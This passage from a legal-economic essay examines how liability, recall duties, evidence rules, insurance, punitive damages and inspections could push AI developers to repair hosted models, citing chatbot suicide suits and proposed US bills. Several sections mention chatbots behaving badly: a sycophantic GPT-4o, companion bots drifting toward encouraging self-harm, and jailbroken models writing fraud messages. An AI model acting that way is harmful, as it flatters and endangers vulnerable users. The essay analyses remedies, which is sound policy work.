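Bexis's conclusion that no claim for failure to recall exists is too strong. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), allows one if the seller learned of the danger after the sale and a reasonable seller would have recalled or retrofitted the product. The instruction's notes cite a 1972 case in which a jury could have found the manufacturer negligent even though it had told owners about the danger and offered to correct it for $500. Bexis relies on a 1993 ruling about an over-the-counter medicine to count California among the states that reject the claim, but in that case the Food and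 Drug Administration had already decided that warnings were enough for the time being. Michigan's highest court refused to impose a duty to recall, but it made an exception for sellers that have assumed such a duty or have "some controlling relationship".

### How a hosted model differs from a lift truck

Cost is central to these rulings. A manufacturer may not know who owns its old machines, and it has to repair them one at a time. Fitting guards to 10,000 machines at $500 each would cost $5 million, plus the cost of finding the owners. If a developer spent the same $5 million building and testing a filter for a hosted model with 10 million users, it would spend 50 cents per user and could protect another million users for very little more. The developer doesn't have to find anyone, because every request already passes through computers that it or its cloud provider runs.

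The law also assumes that the seller has lost control of the product and that the owner can look after it. The owner of a lift truck can hire a mechanic to repair it or stop using it. Lena can stop using the app, but neither she nor anyone she hires can repair the model. When only the developer can repair a model, a rule that requires just a warning leaves the danger in place for everyone who keeps using it.

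However, the concern about improvements applies to AI at least as strongly as to machinery, because developers release better models every few months and updating every old version to the newest standard would be very expensive. The duty would therefore have to cover dangers rather than improvements. It could apply when the developer knows or should know of a substantial risk in a version it still controls, and when the repair would prevent enough harm to justify its expense and the harmless requests it would block.

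The argument that agencies should decide on recalls depends on an agency having the power to order them. American regulators can order recalls of cars and some other products, but no federal agency has a general power to recall chatbots. The export controls on Claude Fable 5 did not directly require a repair. Until an agency gets the power to recall chatbots, leaving recall decisions to agencies in practice leaves them to the developer.

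### Sellers who keep control

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith made a similar argument about connected products in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (*Georgetown Law Journal*, 2014). Smith uses "proximity" to mean a seller's information about, access to, and control over its products and their users. He argues that the reasons for limiting a seller's duties after the sale weaken as its proximity increases. For example, the Restatement's commentary treats constant monitoring of products in use as usually too burdensome, but many sellers now do it for commercial reasons.

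Smith argues that courts could recognise a duty to update without abandoning the Restatement. If a company automatically updates the software of a home security system a year after the sale, a court could treat the update as a new sale and judge the software by what the company knew at the time of the update. A court could also treat a remote update as a "virtual recall". Smith used this term in a 2013 post for Stanford CIS to include automatically updating a product or, in an extreme case, disabling it. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a company that has begun a recall must carry it out with reasonable care. So if a developer repaired its newest model and left a pinned version unrepaired, a claimant could argue that the developer had begun a recall and carried it out carelessly.

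The idea of a new sale fits hosted AI better, because the developer supplies the model again every time it answers a request. A claimant could then argue that the developer was careless to keep supplying a model it knew was dangerous, without having to claim a failure to recall. Smith also points out that the three leading cases recognising a duty to update came from aviation. Aircraft makers kept advising customers on maintenance long after the sale, much as a developer keeps serving its users.

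Rebecca Crootof, also a law professor, writes about companies that use their remote access to change or switch off a device. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019) argues that these companies should bear more of the cost of the resulting physical injuries because they design the devices, write the terms of service and know most about the risks. This makes them the "cheapest cost avoider", the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them. *Accountability for the Internet of Torts* proposes new product liability rules and fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty like those a trustee owes. Her argument addresses harmful interference more directly than neglect, but a company's knowledge and control also support a duty to repair.

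Contracts could still defeat such a duty. Crootof quotes terms from Nest, a maker of smart thermostats, under which a customer's only remedy for not wanting the company's updates is to stop using the product. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia do not enforce clauses that excuse a company in advance for physical injury. Other states enforce some of these clauses, although courts seldom uphold them when consumer goods injure people. A statute creating a duty to update should therefore forbid companies to exclude it in their terms.

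### Objections to a duty to update

A duty that lasts as long as the product can be expensive, even for a company that controls its product centrally. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) reports that the Restatement's two chief drafters described the duty to warn after sale as "timeless" and a "monster duty". A duty to repair could be worse. A developer with eight old versions in service might have to test every fix eight times. But unlike the maker of a lift truck, it can limit the cost by retiring a version, so it can meet the duty by either repairing a dangerous model or withdrawing it.

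User choice is a stronger objection, because an update may take away something that customers chose. A hospital that has tested a pinned version for six months does not want the system's behaviour to change overnight. A company might also use a safety duty as a pretext for changes that benefit only itself. Crootof gives the example of Sonos, which told speaker owners that they would not receive necessary software updates unless they accepted a policy allowing it to collect more data. A good rule would therefore follow the Cyber Resilience Act in separating safety fixes from other changes where possible. It would also forbid companies from attaching new conditions to fixes and give customers time to test a fix unless the danger is urgent.

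Existing sellers have also priced their products and bought insurance expecting that courts will not order repairs. A jury that imposed a duty to repair in 2027 for a decision made in 2024 would upset those expectations. Smith accepts that sellers' greater control does not answer the argument that legislatures and agencies are better placed to create new duties. These points favour a statute with a start date over a sudden ruling. The statute could cover old models by applying to any version that still answers requests after that date.

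A duty based on control might also discourage manufacturers from making products they can update. Smith suggests that a court might treat the inability to receive updates as a design defect in its own right. This would work for a car or a door lock but is less convincing for an open-weight model, which many users choose precisely because the developer cannot change it.

### When a fix becomes evidence

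Developers may also delay a fix because they fear how it will look in court. If a developer repairs its model a week after an injury, the claimant's lawyer will want to tell the jury the developer must have known the old version was dangerous. In federal courts, *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may still admit it for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness. The legal reference work *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* explains that the rule covers new warnings and design changes as well as repairs, so a new filter or system prompt should qualify.

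Textron began putting warnings on the back of its golf cars in 2008, two years after Jenks fell. The judge mentioned this when deciding whether the claim could go ahead, but under Rule 407 a jury could not treat the change as proof that Jenks's car needed the warning.

The timing of a repair matters more for a model that many people use at once. Suppose a developer repairs its newest version on 1 June but leaves a pinned version unchanged. If the pinned version injured a user in May, a jury could not use the repair to find the model defective. If it injures someone in August, the rule no longer protects the developer, because the repair came before the injury. A note to the North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains that a 1997 amendment to the federal rule clarified that it covers only repairs made after the injury. The rule therefore protects a developer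 more if it promptly repairs every version than if it repairs only one.

The exceptions could also matter in AI cases. If a developer disputes that a fix was feasible, the court may let the jury hear that the developer made one a month later. If a developer and a deployer each deny that they controlled a model, the update may help prove who did.

Rule 407 generally does not cover reviews and studies that a company conducts after an accident. A jury could therefore see a frank report like the one OpenAI published on GPT-4o's sycophancy even when it could not hear about the repair, so a company's lawyers may prefer that nobody write one. A legislature could extend the rule's protection to reviews that a developer shares with a regulator, as long as claimants could still obtain the underlying logs and test results.

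State courts use their own versions of the rule. Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) excludes later measures only when they are offered to prove negligence or culpable conduct, and Iowa lets juries hear about them in strict liability claims over manufacturing defects. Under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer about a defect can help prove that defect. The Texas rule gives a company a reason to stay silent when section 10 would require it to warn.

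### The chatbot injury suits

American courts have begun to hear cases about chatbots, including several brought by parents whose children died by suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk with invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had business ties to the company. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a chatbot was a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the Restatement mainly covers "tangible personal property". In May 2025 the federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

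The claims were mainly about how the company had designed the app and offered it to minors, more than about any particular update it had failed to make. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle the case, along with suits by families in other states, on terms they did not publish, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. By then Character Technologies had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. Under Rule 407, Garcia could not have used that change to prove the earlier app defective, but she could have used it to show that the change was feasible if the company had denied this.

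Conduct after release is more prominent in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in a California court in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm but that the company did not step in. An amended complaint alleges that OpenAI relaxed its rules for conversations about self-harm twice in the year before he died. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

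The allegations about relaxed rules may be easier to prove than a claim over a missing update, because a claimant can compare the versions before and after a change to show that it made the product worse. For a missing update, the claimant must show what the developer could have built, when, and that it would have prevented the harm. The flagged messages would matter for either claim, because they bear on what OpenAI knew while it still controlled the model.

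In November 2025, seven more suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic update in April 2025 could be important evidence for people who suffered harm later that year. Rule 407 would not bar this evidence in a court that follows the federal wording, because the withdrawal came before their injuries.

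Developers may argue that nobody told the model to behave as it did. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the complaints against Character Technologies to describe "autonomous drift", in which a companion chatbot gradually moves towards encouraging self-harm without any instruction from the user. Yao would apply strict product liability to such cases and use the conversation log as the main evidence. California's AB 316 already limits the developers' argument by barring companies from using an AI system's autonomy as a complete defence, though claimants must still prove the rest of their case.

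### Two bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. Injured people and state attorneys general could sue a developer for careless design or inadequate warnings, among other grounds. The Act would settle whether AI systems count as products, a question the court in *Garcia* had to answer for itself. But calling a model a product does not settle whether a court should judge it as it was at release or on the day of the injury. A federal law meant to encourage updates should specify the day of the injury for any version the developer still controls.

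Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect AI developers from some claims. If a doctor or lawyer used an AI system in serving a client, the developer would be immune from civil suits over the system's errors, as long as it had published certain documents about the model and its limits. The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new way the model fails. The bill would not protect reckless or fraudulent developers.

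The 30-day deadline gives developers a reason to look for problems in released models and disclose them promptly. But the condition concerns documentation rather than repair. If a developer finds that its model misreads the doses of a heart drug and describes the fault accurately in its documents, it could keep its immunity without fixing the model. Every doctor using the model would then have to notice the change in the documents and work around the fault. Like the Restatement, the RISE Act would favor warnings. That might suit a model that doctors run themselves, but for a hosted model Congress could also require the developer to fix serious faults or withdraw the version.

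### Protection in return for certification

The RISE Act would give developers immunity in return for disclosure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes liability protection in return for outside certification of a developer's safety practices. The government would authorise private bodies to set and check a heightened standard of care. Developers of the most capable models could choose to join, which would protect them from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, and the government would guard against their competing by lowering their standards.

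The proposal's most useful feature for upkeep is that it covers the company rather than a particular model. Ball argues that models change too often, sometimes almost weekly, to serve as the unit of regulation. Before anyone was hurt, a certifier could examine how the company handles jailbreak reports, monitors use and releases fixes, whereas a court usually examines one injury years later.

Victims of misuse, such as someone defrauded with the help of a jailbroken model, could not recover their losses from the developer, even if the certifier had done its work badly. Certifiers that depend on developers for fees may also be reluctant to fail them, so Ball's safeguards would have to work well. Much would depend on what counts as misuse. OpenAI's reference to its terms of use in the *Raine* case suggests that developers would try to describe many injuries as misuse.

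The certificate's protection from lawsuits is valuable only to a company that expects to lose some, and under section 11 most developers have little reason to fear a claim for a missing repair. A legislature that wants developers to accept continuing inspection in exchange for that protection should therefore first create a duty to repair hosted models.

The protection should also depend on what the company does after it receives the certificate. Suppose a developer passes its review in January, receives a clear report of a jailbreak in March, and still has not fixed it when a criminal uses it in September. Unconditional immunity would still protect the developer. The victim could sue if the immunity lapsed for any serious flaw that the developer had known about for, say, 60 days without fixing it or withdrawing the version.

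## Working out whether liability alone pays for upkeep

Liability will make a firm maintain its models only if neglect costs the firm more than upkeep. The firm can work this out before anyone is hurt, and so can a legislator deciding whether inspectors must also check the work.

### What upkeep saves the firm

Suppose that a year's upkeep costs B and lowers the chance of a serious accident from p₀ to p₁. If the accident would cause a loss of L, upkeep is worth its cost to society when

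B < (p₀ − p₁) × L.

American lawyers call a version of this the Hand formula, after the judge Learned Hand, who used it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case with the same reasoning. The court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer therefore can't excuse neglecting its models by showing that its competitors do the same.

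Suppose $8 million of upkeep lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%. Expected harm falls by $20 million, so society is $12 million better off after paying for the work. A firm that expected to pay for the whole loss would do the upkeep.

Most firms expect to pay less. Some victims never sue or can't prove their case, and a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If q is the chance that the firm has to pay when harm occurs, D is the damages and A is the firm's assets, the firm does the upkeep only when

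B < (p₀ − p₁) × q × (the smaller of D and A).

| Situation | What upkeep saves the firm | Does it spend $8 million? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for every harm and can afford to | $20 million | Yes |
| It pays for 30% of harms | $6 million | No |
| It pays for every harm but owns only $200 million | $4 million | No |
| It pays for 30% of harms and owns only $200 million | $1.2 million | No |
| It pays for 30% of harms, but courts multiply damages by 1/0.3 | $20 million | Yes |
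| The same multiplied damages, but it owns only $200 million | $1.2 million | No |

Multiplying damages makes up for harms that the firm never pays for, but it doesn't help when the firm can't pay. Ordinary damages would already bankrupt a firm with $200 million, so a larger award would not change its incentives. Multiplication also raises the amount a firm must own for the threat of damages to work. If the $1 billion loss falls on one victim with a 30% chance of winning, damages must be about $3.3 billion to give the firm the full incentive. If it falls on 100,000 people and 30% of them sue, the multiplied awards total $1 billion.

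Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm takes too little care when it cannot pay everything it might owe. Such a "judgment-proof" firm may also enter a business that it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. A small company that connects a model to thousands of customers' bank accounts would be in much the same position.

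Shavell shows that negligence can work better than strict liability against a firm with limited assets. Suppose a firm owns $300 million, and upkeep costs $8 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability the firm pays for any accident, whether or not it did the upkeep, so the work saves it an average of 2% of $300 million, or $6 million, and it skips the work. Under negligence a firm that did the upkeep owes nothing, so the work saves it the full 3%, or $9 million, and it goes ahead. With these numbers, a firm does the upkeep under strict liability only if it owns more than $400 million, and under negligence only if it owns more than about $267 million.

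The advantage disappears if courts can't tell good upkeep from bad, because a token effort would then be enough to escape liability. Europe's strict liability avoids this problem because the court doesn't have to judge the quality of the firm's work.

### When liability needs regulation beside it

Regulation can work even if no victim sues and the firm couldn't pay for the harm, but it has weaknesses too. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, some of these factors favor liability and others favor regulation.

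Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability to detailed rules. A developer has the conversation logs and test results and knows what a fix would cost, while a regulator would often be guessing. But this advantage depends on the firm. A dentist's practice that uses a chatbot to book appointments knows almost nothing about prompt injection, and a regulator that receives reports from hundreds of firms may notice a new attack before any one of them does.

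Whether a firm can pay for the harm its AI causes depends on the size of both the harm and the firm. Any established company could compensate a family for deleted photographs. Even a very rich developer might be unable to pay for the damage if its model helped someone start an epidemic, and the makers of many small AI products could not pay for one serious injury.

The main weakness of liability for AI is that most people who are harmed are unlikely to sue. A job applicant whom a flawed tool ranks last will rarely learn why. Someone who loses money to a fraudster has no way to tell that a jailbroken model wrote the messages. When a flaw costs each of a million users $20, suing isn't worth anyone's time unless they can sue together. People like Lena, with an obvious injury and a saved chat history, are the exception.

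Liability usually costs less to enforce than inspection rules. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm has occurred, while courts consider negligence only after harm. If 500 firms use a model and three of them hurt someone, courts examine three firms, while inspectors might have to visit all 500. But older American estimates put the administrative costs of lawsuits at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

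These conditions suggest dividing the work between inspection and liability by type of firm and harm. A few developers supply the models behind a large number of products, so inspecting the developers costs little per person protected. Most small deployers could be left to liability, except where one could cause a disaster or where victims would not know they had been harmed. This is my reading of the conditions rather than Shavell's, since he was writing about accidents in general. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he assumes that the regulator knows too little about risk and that firms sometimes escape suit or cannot pay. Under those assumptions, either liability or regulation can turn out better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one.

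### What happened when aircraft makers stopped being liable

Liability can also make the people it protects less careful. If an owner expects the manufacturer to pay for an accident, the owner has less reason to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is hard to measure because a change in liability normally also changes the manufacturer's behaviour.

A 1994 American law, the General Aviation Revitalization Act, got round this difficulty by ending manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Companies such as Cessna had been facing lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier, and about 65% of the fleet passed the age limit as soon as the law took effect. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) noted that manufacturers could do very little about an aircraft's design when it turned 18, so any sudden change in accidents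 at that age should come from its owner or pilot.

The study followed 20,000 aircraft from a national registry of more than 210,000 from 1982 to 2003. Because accidents are rare, it drew half the sample from aircraft that had been in one, then weighted the results to correct for this. It compared aircraft on either side of the age limit before and after 1994, controlling for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effects of ageing.

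The chance of an aircraft accident fell by about 11% when the manufacturer stopped being liable. Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) gives 13.6% for the version published in 2012. A separate test using only aircraft that turned 18 after the law passed gave a result similar to the 11% estimate. When Helland and Tabarrok ran the test as if the law had come into force in 1987, they found no effect, as one would hope. The strictest comparison, between aircraft aged 17 and 19, suggested a fall of about 15% but was not statistically significant.

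Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful. They retired old aircraft sooner and flew much less at night. Helland and Tabarrok had no general records of precautions such as inspections and seat belts, so they looked at aircraft that crashed solely because of the weather, reasoning that these were close to a random sample. After the law, older aircraft in this group were more likely to have been inspected in the past year, and their crews were more likely to have worn seat belts.

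It is less clear how many serious accidents the law prevented. In the 2008 paper, the decline was entirely in minor accidents, which makes its estimate of 58 fewer deaths hard to accept. Tabarrok's post reports that in the published version major accidents also declined when no mechanical failure was involved.

The study also cannot show that ending liability makes products safer overall. It isolates the owners' response because the manufacturers had already finished their work. A developer that runs a hosted model still makes decisions about its safety every week, and might make worse ones without liability. Helland and Tabarrok warn that people may not react the same way elsewhere, because small aircraft are heavily regulated and their owners have a lot of safety information.

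For AI, the finding matters most for deployers. Lena couldn't have repaired her companion app, no matter how careful she was. But a firm that connects a model to its refund system decides whether a clerk checks the payments, and it may drop the clerk if it expects the developer to pay for mistakes. Suppose the clerk would prevent $10 million of expected losses, and courts always make the developer pay 60% of each loss. The clerk saves the deployer only $4 million, so if the clerk costs $5 million, the deployer won't keep the clerk.

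No fixed split of the loss gives both firms a full reason to take care. A negligence rule can do better in theory, because a developer that has maintained its model properly owes nothing. The deployer then expects to bear the loss, so it keeps the clerk. In Europe, where liability is strict, the two firms have to create this incentive through their contract, which could require the deployer to repay the developer for harm that resulted from removing a human check.

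Heavy liability can also keep old products in use. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses in the small-aircraft industry rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame these expenses for a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft, and estimate that the resulting older fleet had a 25% to 35% higher accident rate from 1981 to 2000. Higher prices also pushed buyers towards homebuilt planes, which crash more often. I would be cautious about blaming liability for the whole fall in sales, since demand for small aircraft also depends on other things. But something similar could happen with AI. If liability made hosted models expensive, some firms would download open-weight models and run them without safeguards or updates.

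### Boiler insurers

Insurance can give a firm a reason to maintain its models even if the firm owns too little to cover the harm they might cause. Suppose the firm with $200 million buys $1 billion of cover at a price equal to the expected loss. An insurer that can see whether the firm does its upkeep charges $10 million if it does and $30 million if it doesn't. The upkeep costs $8 million and saves the firm $20 million in premiums, so it is worth doing.

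Steam boilers are the classic example. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The next year businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in Connecticut. They borrowed the idea from Manchester, England, where an association of steam users had been inspecting its members' boilers since the 1850s. The Hartford company sold insurance with regular inspections, and an owner who refused to fix a corroded plate could lose coverage.

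Boilers suited this arrangement because an inspector could tap the plates and test the safety valve, and the company could apply what it learned at one factory to the next. Boilers also blew up one at a time, so the premiums from thousands of sound boilers could pay for the few that failed.

Yet insurance did not solve the problem, partly because nobody had to buy it. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted legal rules for boilers two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers then produced a national code. Many American states still accept inspections by insurers' qualified inspectors in place of their own.

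### Insuring AI

Insurance for AI is at a much earlier stage, and some insurers have been trying to avoid covering it. In 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude claims involving AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion must pay for its own AI accidents. That keeps firms careful when they have enough money to pay, but the victims of a firm that doesn't may get nothing.

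Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, which is unusually close to insurance against poor upkeep. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has published a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and combines insurance with audits against it.

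These policies could work like boiler insurance if the insurer can see what the firm does. Shavell found that insurance leads to proper care when insurers can link the price to precautions, and that it can weaken care when they cannot. He thought insurers could check equipment more easily than conduct, such as how well a utility trains the operators of its nuclear plant. An AI insurer can likewise test whether a filter blocks this month's attacks, but will find it harder to know whether engineers read users' reports. It also needs to know that customers get the version it tested, which developers' published information rarely shows.

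Another reason to doubt that insurers will make AI much safer is that they care about the claims they expect to pay, not about all the harm. If only 30% of harms lead to payment, the fair premium in the example falls from $30 million to $9 million for a neglected model, and from $10 million to $3 million for a maintained one. Upkeep then saves only $6 million in premiums, so the firm skips it again. Insurance solves the problem of a firm having too little money to pay claims, but it doesn't help when victims never sue.

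Competition can weaken insurers' demands too. A firm that finds one insurer's tests too expensive can move to another that asks only for a questionnaire. The stricter insurer might attract firms with lower premiums if its clients had fewer accidents, but it would need years of claims to show that they do, and by then both the models and the attacks will have changed.

The biggest difference from boilers is that one flaw can affect every user at once. If ten thousand companies build on the same model and someone finds a new way to hijack it, they may all claim in the same week. Insurers have faced something like this with ordinary software. The NotPetya malware spread through companies around the world in 2017, and the drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, then settled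 with the remaining insurers in early 2024. By then, Lloyd's had told its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks from their policies. Insurers may find it easier to exclude losses of this kind than to prevent them.

### Raising damages

Courts can raise damages to make up for harms that nobody claims for. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's loss, if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A firm that is held liable for 30% of its harms would owe 3.33 times the loss each time, including 2.33 times the loss in punitive damages. A firm that is always held liable would owe no punitive damages, however badly it had behaved.

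American courts instead base punitive damages on how reprehensible the conduct was and often on how rich the defendant is, and Polinsky and Shavell criticise both practices. The law also limits the amount. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages in maritime cases may not exceed compensatory damages. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* argues that this 1:1 ratio lacks a sound scientific basis because the Court relied on the median ratio in samples of verdicts. The ratio does not apply to AI cases, but it may influence the judges who decide them.

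Even doubled damages would be enough in the example. The firm would pay $2 billion in 30% of cases, so upkeep would save it $12 million, well above its $8 million cost. Doubling would not be enough if the firm paid for fewer than 20% of its harms. The share is probably that low for fraud committed with a jailbroken model, because victims seldom know which model was involved. It is probably higher for an injury like Lena's, and a court that used one multiplier for both would set the wrong damages for at least one of them.

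Courts would also struggle to estimate the share of harms that go uncompensated, because those cases never reach them. For AI, the developer's logs might be a better source than verdicts, if they record how many users experienced the same failure.

Another objection to punitive damages, raised by Polinsky and Shavell, is that they often fall on a company's shareholders and customers and not on the employees at fault. This matters if the aim is punishment, but less if it is deterrence, since shareholders who lose money have a reason to hire managers who do the upkeep. Most European countries don't award punitive damages in private claims, so a regulator's fine would have to take their place.

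Punitive damages might also help with disasters that no firm could pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding them in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. In the example, the firm with $200 million ignores $800 million of a possible $1 billion loss. If neglecting upkeep raises the risk of that loss by 2 percentage points, the firm ignores $16 million of expected harm. Suppose the same neglect adds a 20-point chance of a minor incident that does $1 million of damage. Courts could add $80 million, which the firm could afford, to the award for each such incident. This would raise the firm's expected cost of neglect by the missing $16 million.

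Basing damages for a small accident on how close it came to being a huge one is attractive because the firm pays before a disaster happens. But a judge or jury would have to estimate how close it came, and reasonable experts could differ by a factor of a hundred. The firm would also have a strong reason to hide minor incidents, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

### Making firms buy cover

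A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it may cause has little reason to buy insurance. The firm with $200 million would spend $18 million on upkeep and a full policy, but if it does neither, it expects to lose only $6 million (3% of $200 million). Four-fifths of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A government that wants such firms insured therefore has to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers.

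Requiring firms to buy insurance can reduce upkeep if insurers can't price the cover properly. Suppose a firm owns $500 million. Without insurance, upkeep saves it $10 million, so it does the work. Now a new law makes it buy $1 billion of cover from an insurer that charges every firm the same. The firm's own money is no longer at risk, so upkeep saves it nothing and it stops doing it. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurances* (2004) finds more generally that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. When they can't, it may be better to let only firms with enough assets take part. For AI, that would favour the largest developers and shut out small firms whose products do far more good than harm.

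I think compulsory insurance should therefore start with risks that insurers can test, such as those from an agent that can move money. A law could also require the firm to pay the first part of any loss itself, so that neglect still costs it something. A legislature that combines compulsory insurance with multiplied damages must decide whether the policy covers the punitive part, since some American states forbid insuring it.

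Nuclear power is the best-known precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to arrange cover and limits their liability for an accident. Each site now has about $500 million of private insurance. If that ran out, the owners of all the country's large reactors would contribute to a shared fund, bringing the total to around $16 billion. Because each owner may have to pay for accidents at other reactors, each has a reason to care how well the others are maintained. A similar fund might give AI developers a reason to care about the upkeep of each other's systems.

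Kierans and colleagues draw two lessons from nuclear law. First, a liability cap can persuade firms to accept strict safety standards, so the paper suggests that a federal body certify AI developers. Second, nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. A similar rule for AI would hold developers responsible for some misuse, whereas Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from claims over misuse.

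The cap also raises the main objection. Kierans and colleagues accept that limiting liability does not limit the harm. The calculation shows that a firm with $50 billion that can never owe more than $200 million has the same reason to do upkeep as a firm with only $200 million. Compulsory insurance was meant to close the gap between the harm a firm causes and what it pays, and a cap that wins the industry's cooperation reopens it.

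In Japan, unlimited liability did not ensure that a nuclear operator could pay for an accident. The law required only ¥120 billion of cover for a plant the size of Fukushima Daiichi. After the 2011 accident, the government estimated the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion, and the state had to take control of the operator to keep it going. Kierans and colleagues cite research that blames part of the disaster on "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance with the rules. An AI insurer could make the same mistake if it accepted a developer's paperwork without testing the developer's models.

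## Designing inspections that lead to repairs

Inspecting a developer's models prevents harm only if the inspector looks at what is causing the harm and reports it honestly, and the developer then repairs it. Studies of car, workplace and factory inspections have found effects ranging from nothing detectable to a large improvement.

### Safer cars and the same number of accidents

In Norway, researchers randomly assigned 204,000 cars to different inspection schedules. Inspectors examined 46,000 every year for three years, another 46,000 once in that time, and the other 112,000 not at all. The inspected cars ended up in better condition than the rest, but the researchers found no difference in accident rates over four years.

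The uninspected cars in Norway's experiment still faced random roadside checks, according to *The Impact of Periodic Passenger Vehicle Safety Inspection Programs on Roadway Fatalities* (2023), an American study that reviews the experiment. The result therefore shows only what scheduled inspections add to roadside checks, and they might add more in places without roadside checks.

The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. *Vehicle Safety Inspections* (2015), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports estimates that a failed component plays a part in about 2% to 7% of American crashes. If the share in Norway was 5% and inspections prevented a third of those crashes, accidents would fall by less than 2%. If one car in 20 had an accident each year, chance alone could make the accident rates of the yearly-inspection and uninspected groups differ by about 2.4% in either direction,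 even with so many cars.

After 1995, Norway introduced periodic inspections for all cars, and researchers matched the inspection records with an insurer's accident records. Cars with more defects had more accidents before inspection, and inspections greatly reduced the defects, but the accident rate did not fall. The researchers suggest that drivers may be more careful when their brakes are weak and less careful once they are fixed. Owners who neglect their cars may also be the worst drivers, and repairs would not improve their driving.

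New Jersey stopped requiring car safety inspections in August 2010. *It's No Accident* (Hoagland and Woolley, 2018) compared the state with a "synthetic" New Jersey, a weighted mix of states that had kept inspections and whose earlier death rates had moved like New Jersey's. For deaths involving car failure, the mix was about 41% Massachusetts, 32% Virginia and 26% Rhode Island. By 2015 these deaths had not risen significantly in New Jersey relative to the synthetic one. But car failure contributes to only about 3% of American road deaths, or around 17 deaths a year in New Jersey. If the repeal had raised that number by a quarter, the four extra deaths a year would have been hard to tell from ordinary variation.

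The American study of 2023 reached the opposite conclusion. It covered fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1975 to 2018, and compared states with and without inspections, controlling for lasting differences between states, national trends, drunk driving and other factors. States with inspections had 5.5% fewer deaths per 100,000 registered cars, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4% to 10.6%. An analysis with more years and fewer control variables found 2.8% fewer deaths, with a confidence interval that reached zero.

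The 5.5% estimate is hard to reconcile with police records, which list a vehicle defect in just over 3% of the fatal crashes. For the estimate to be right, inspections would have had to prevent more deaths than all the recorded defects caused. The study argues that police miss many defects, and that worn tyres can make a crash on a wet road worse even if the officer blames only the rain. Both are plausible, but states that keep inspections may also differ from the others in ways the controls did not capture.

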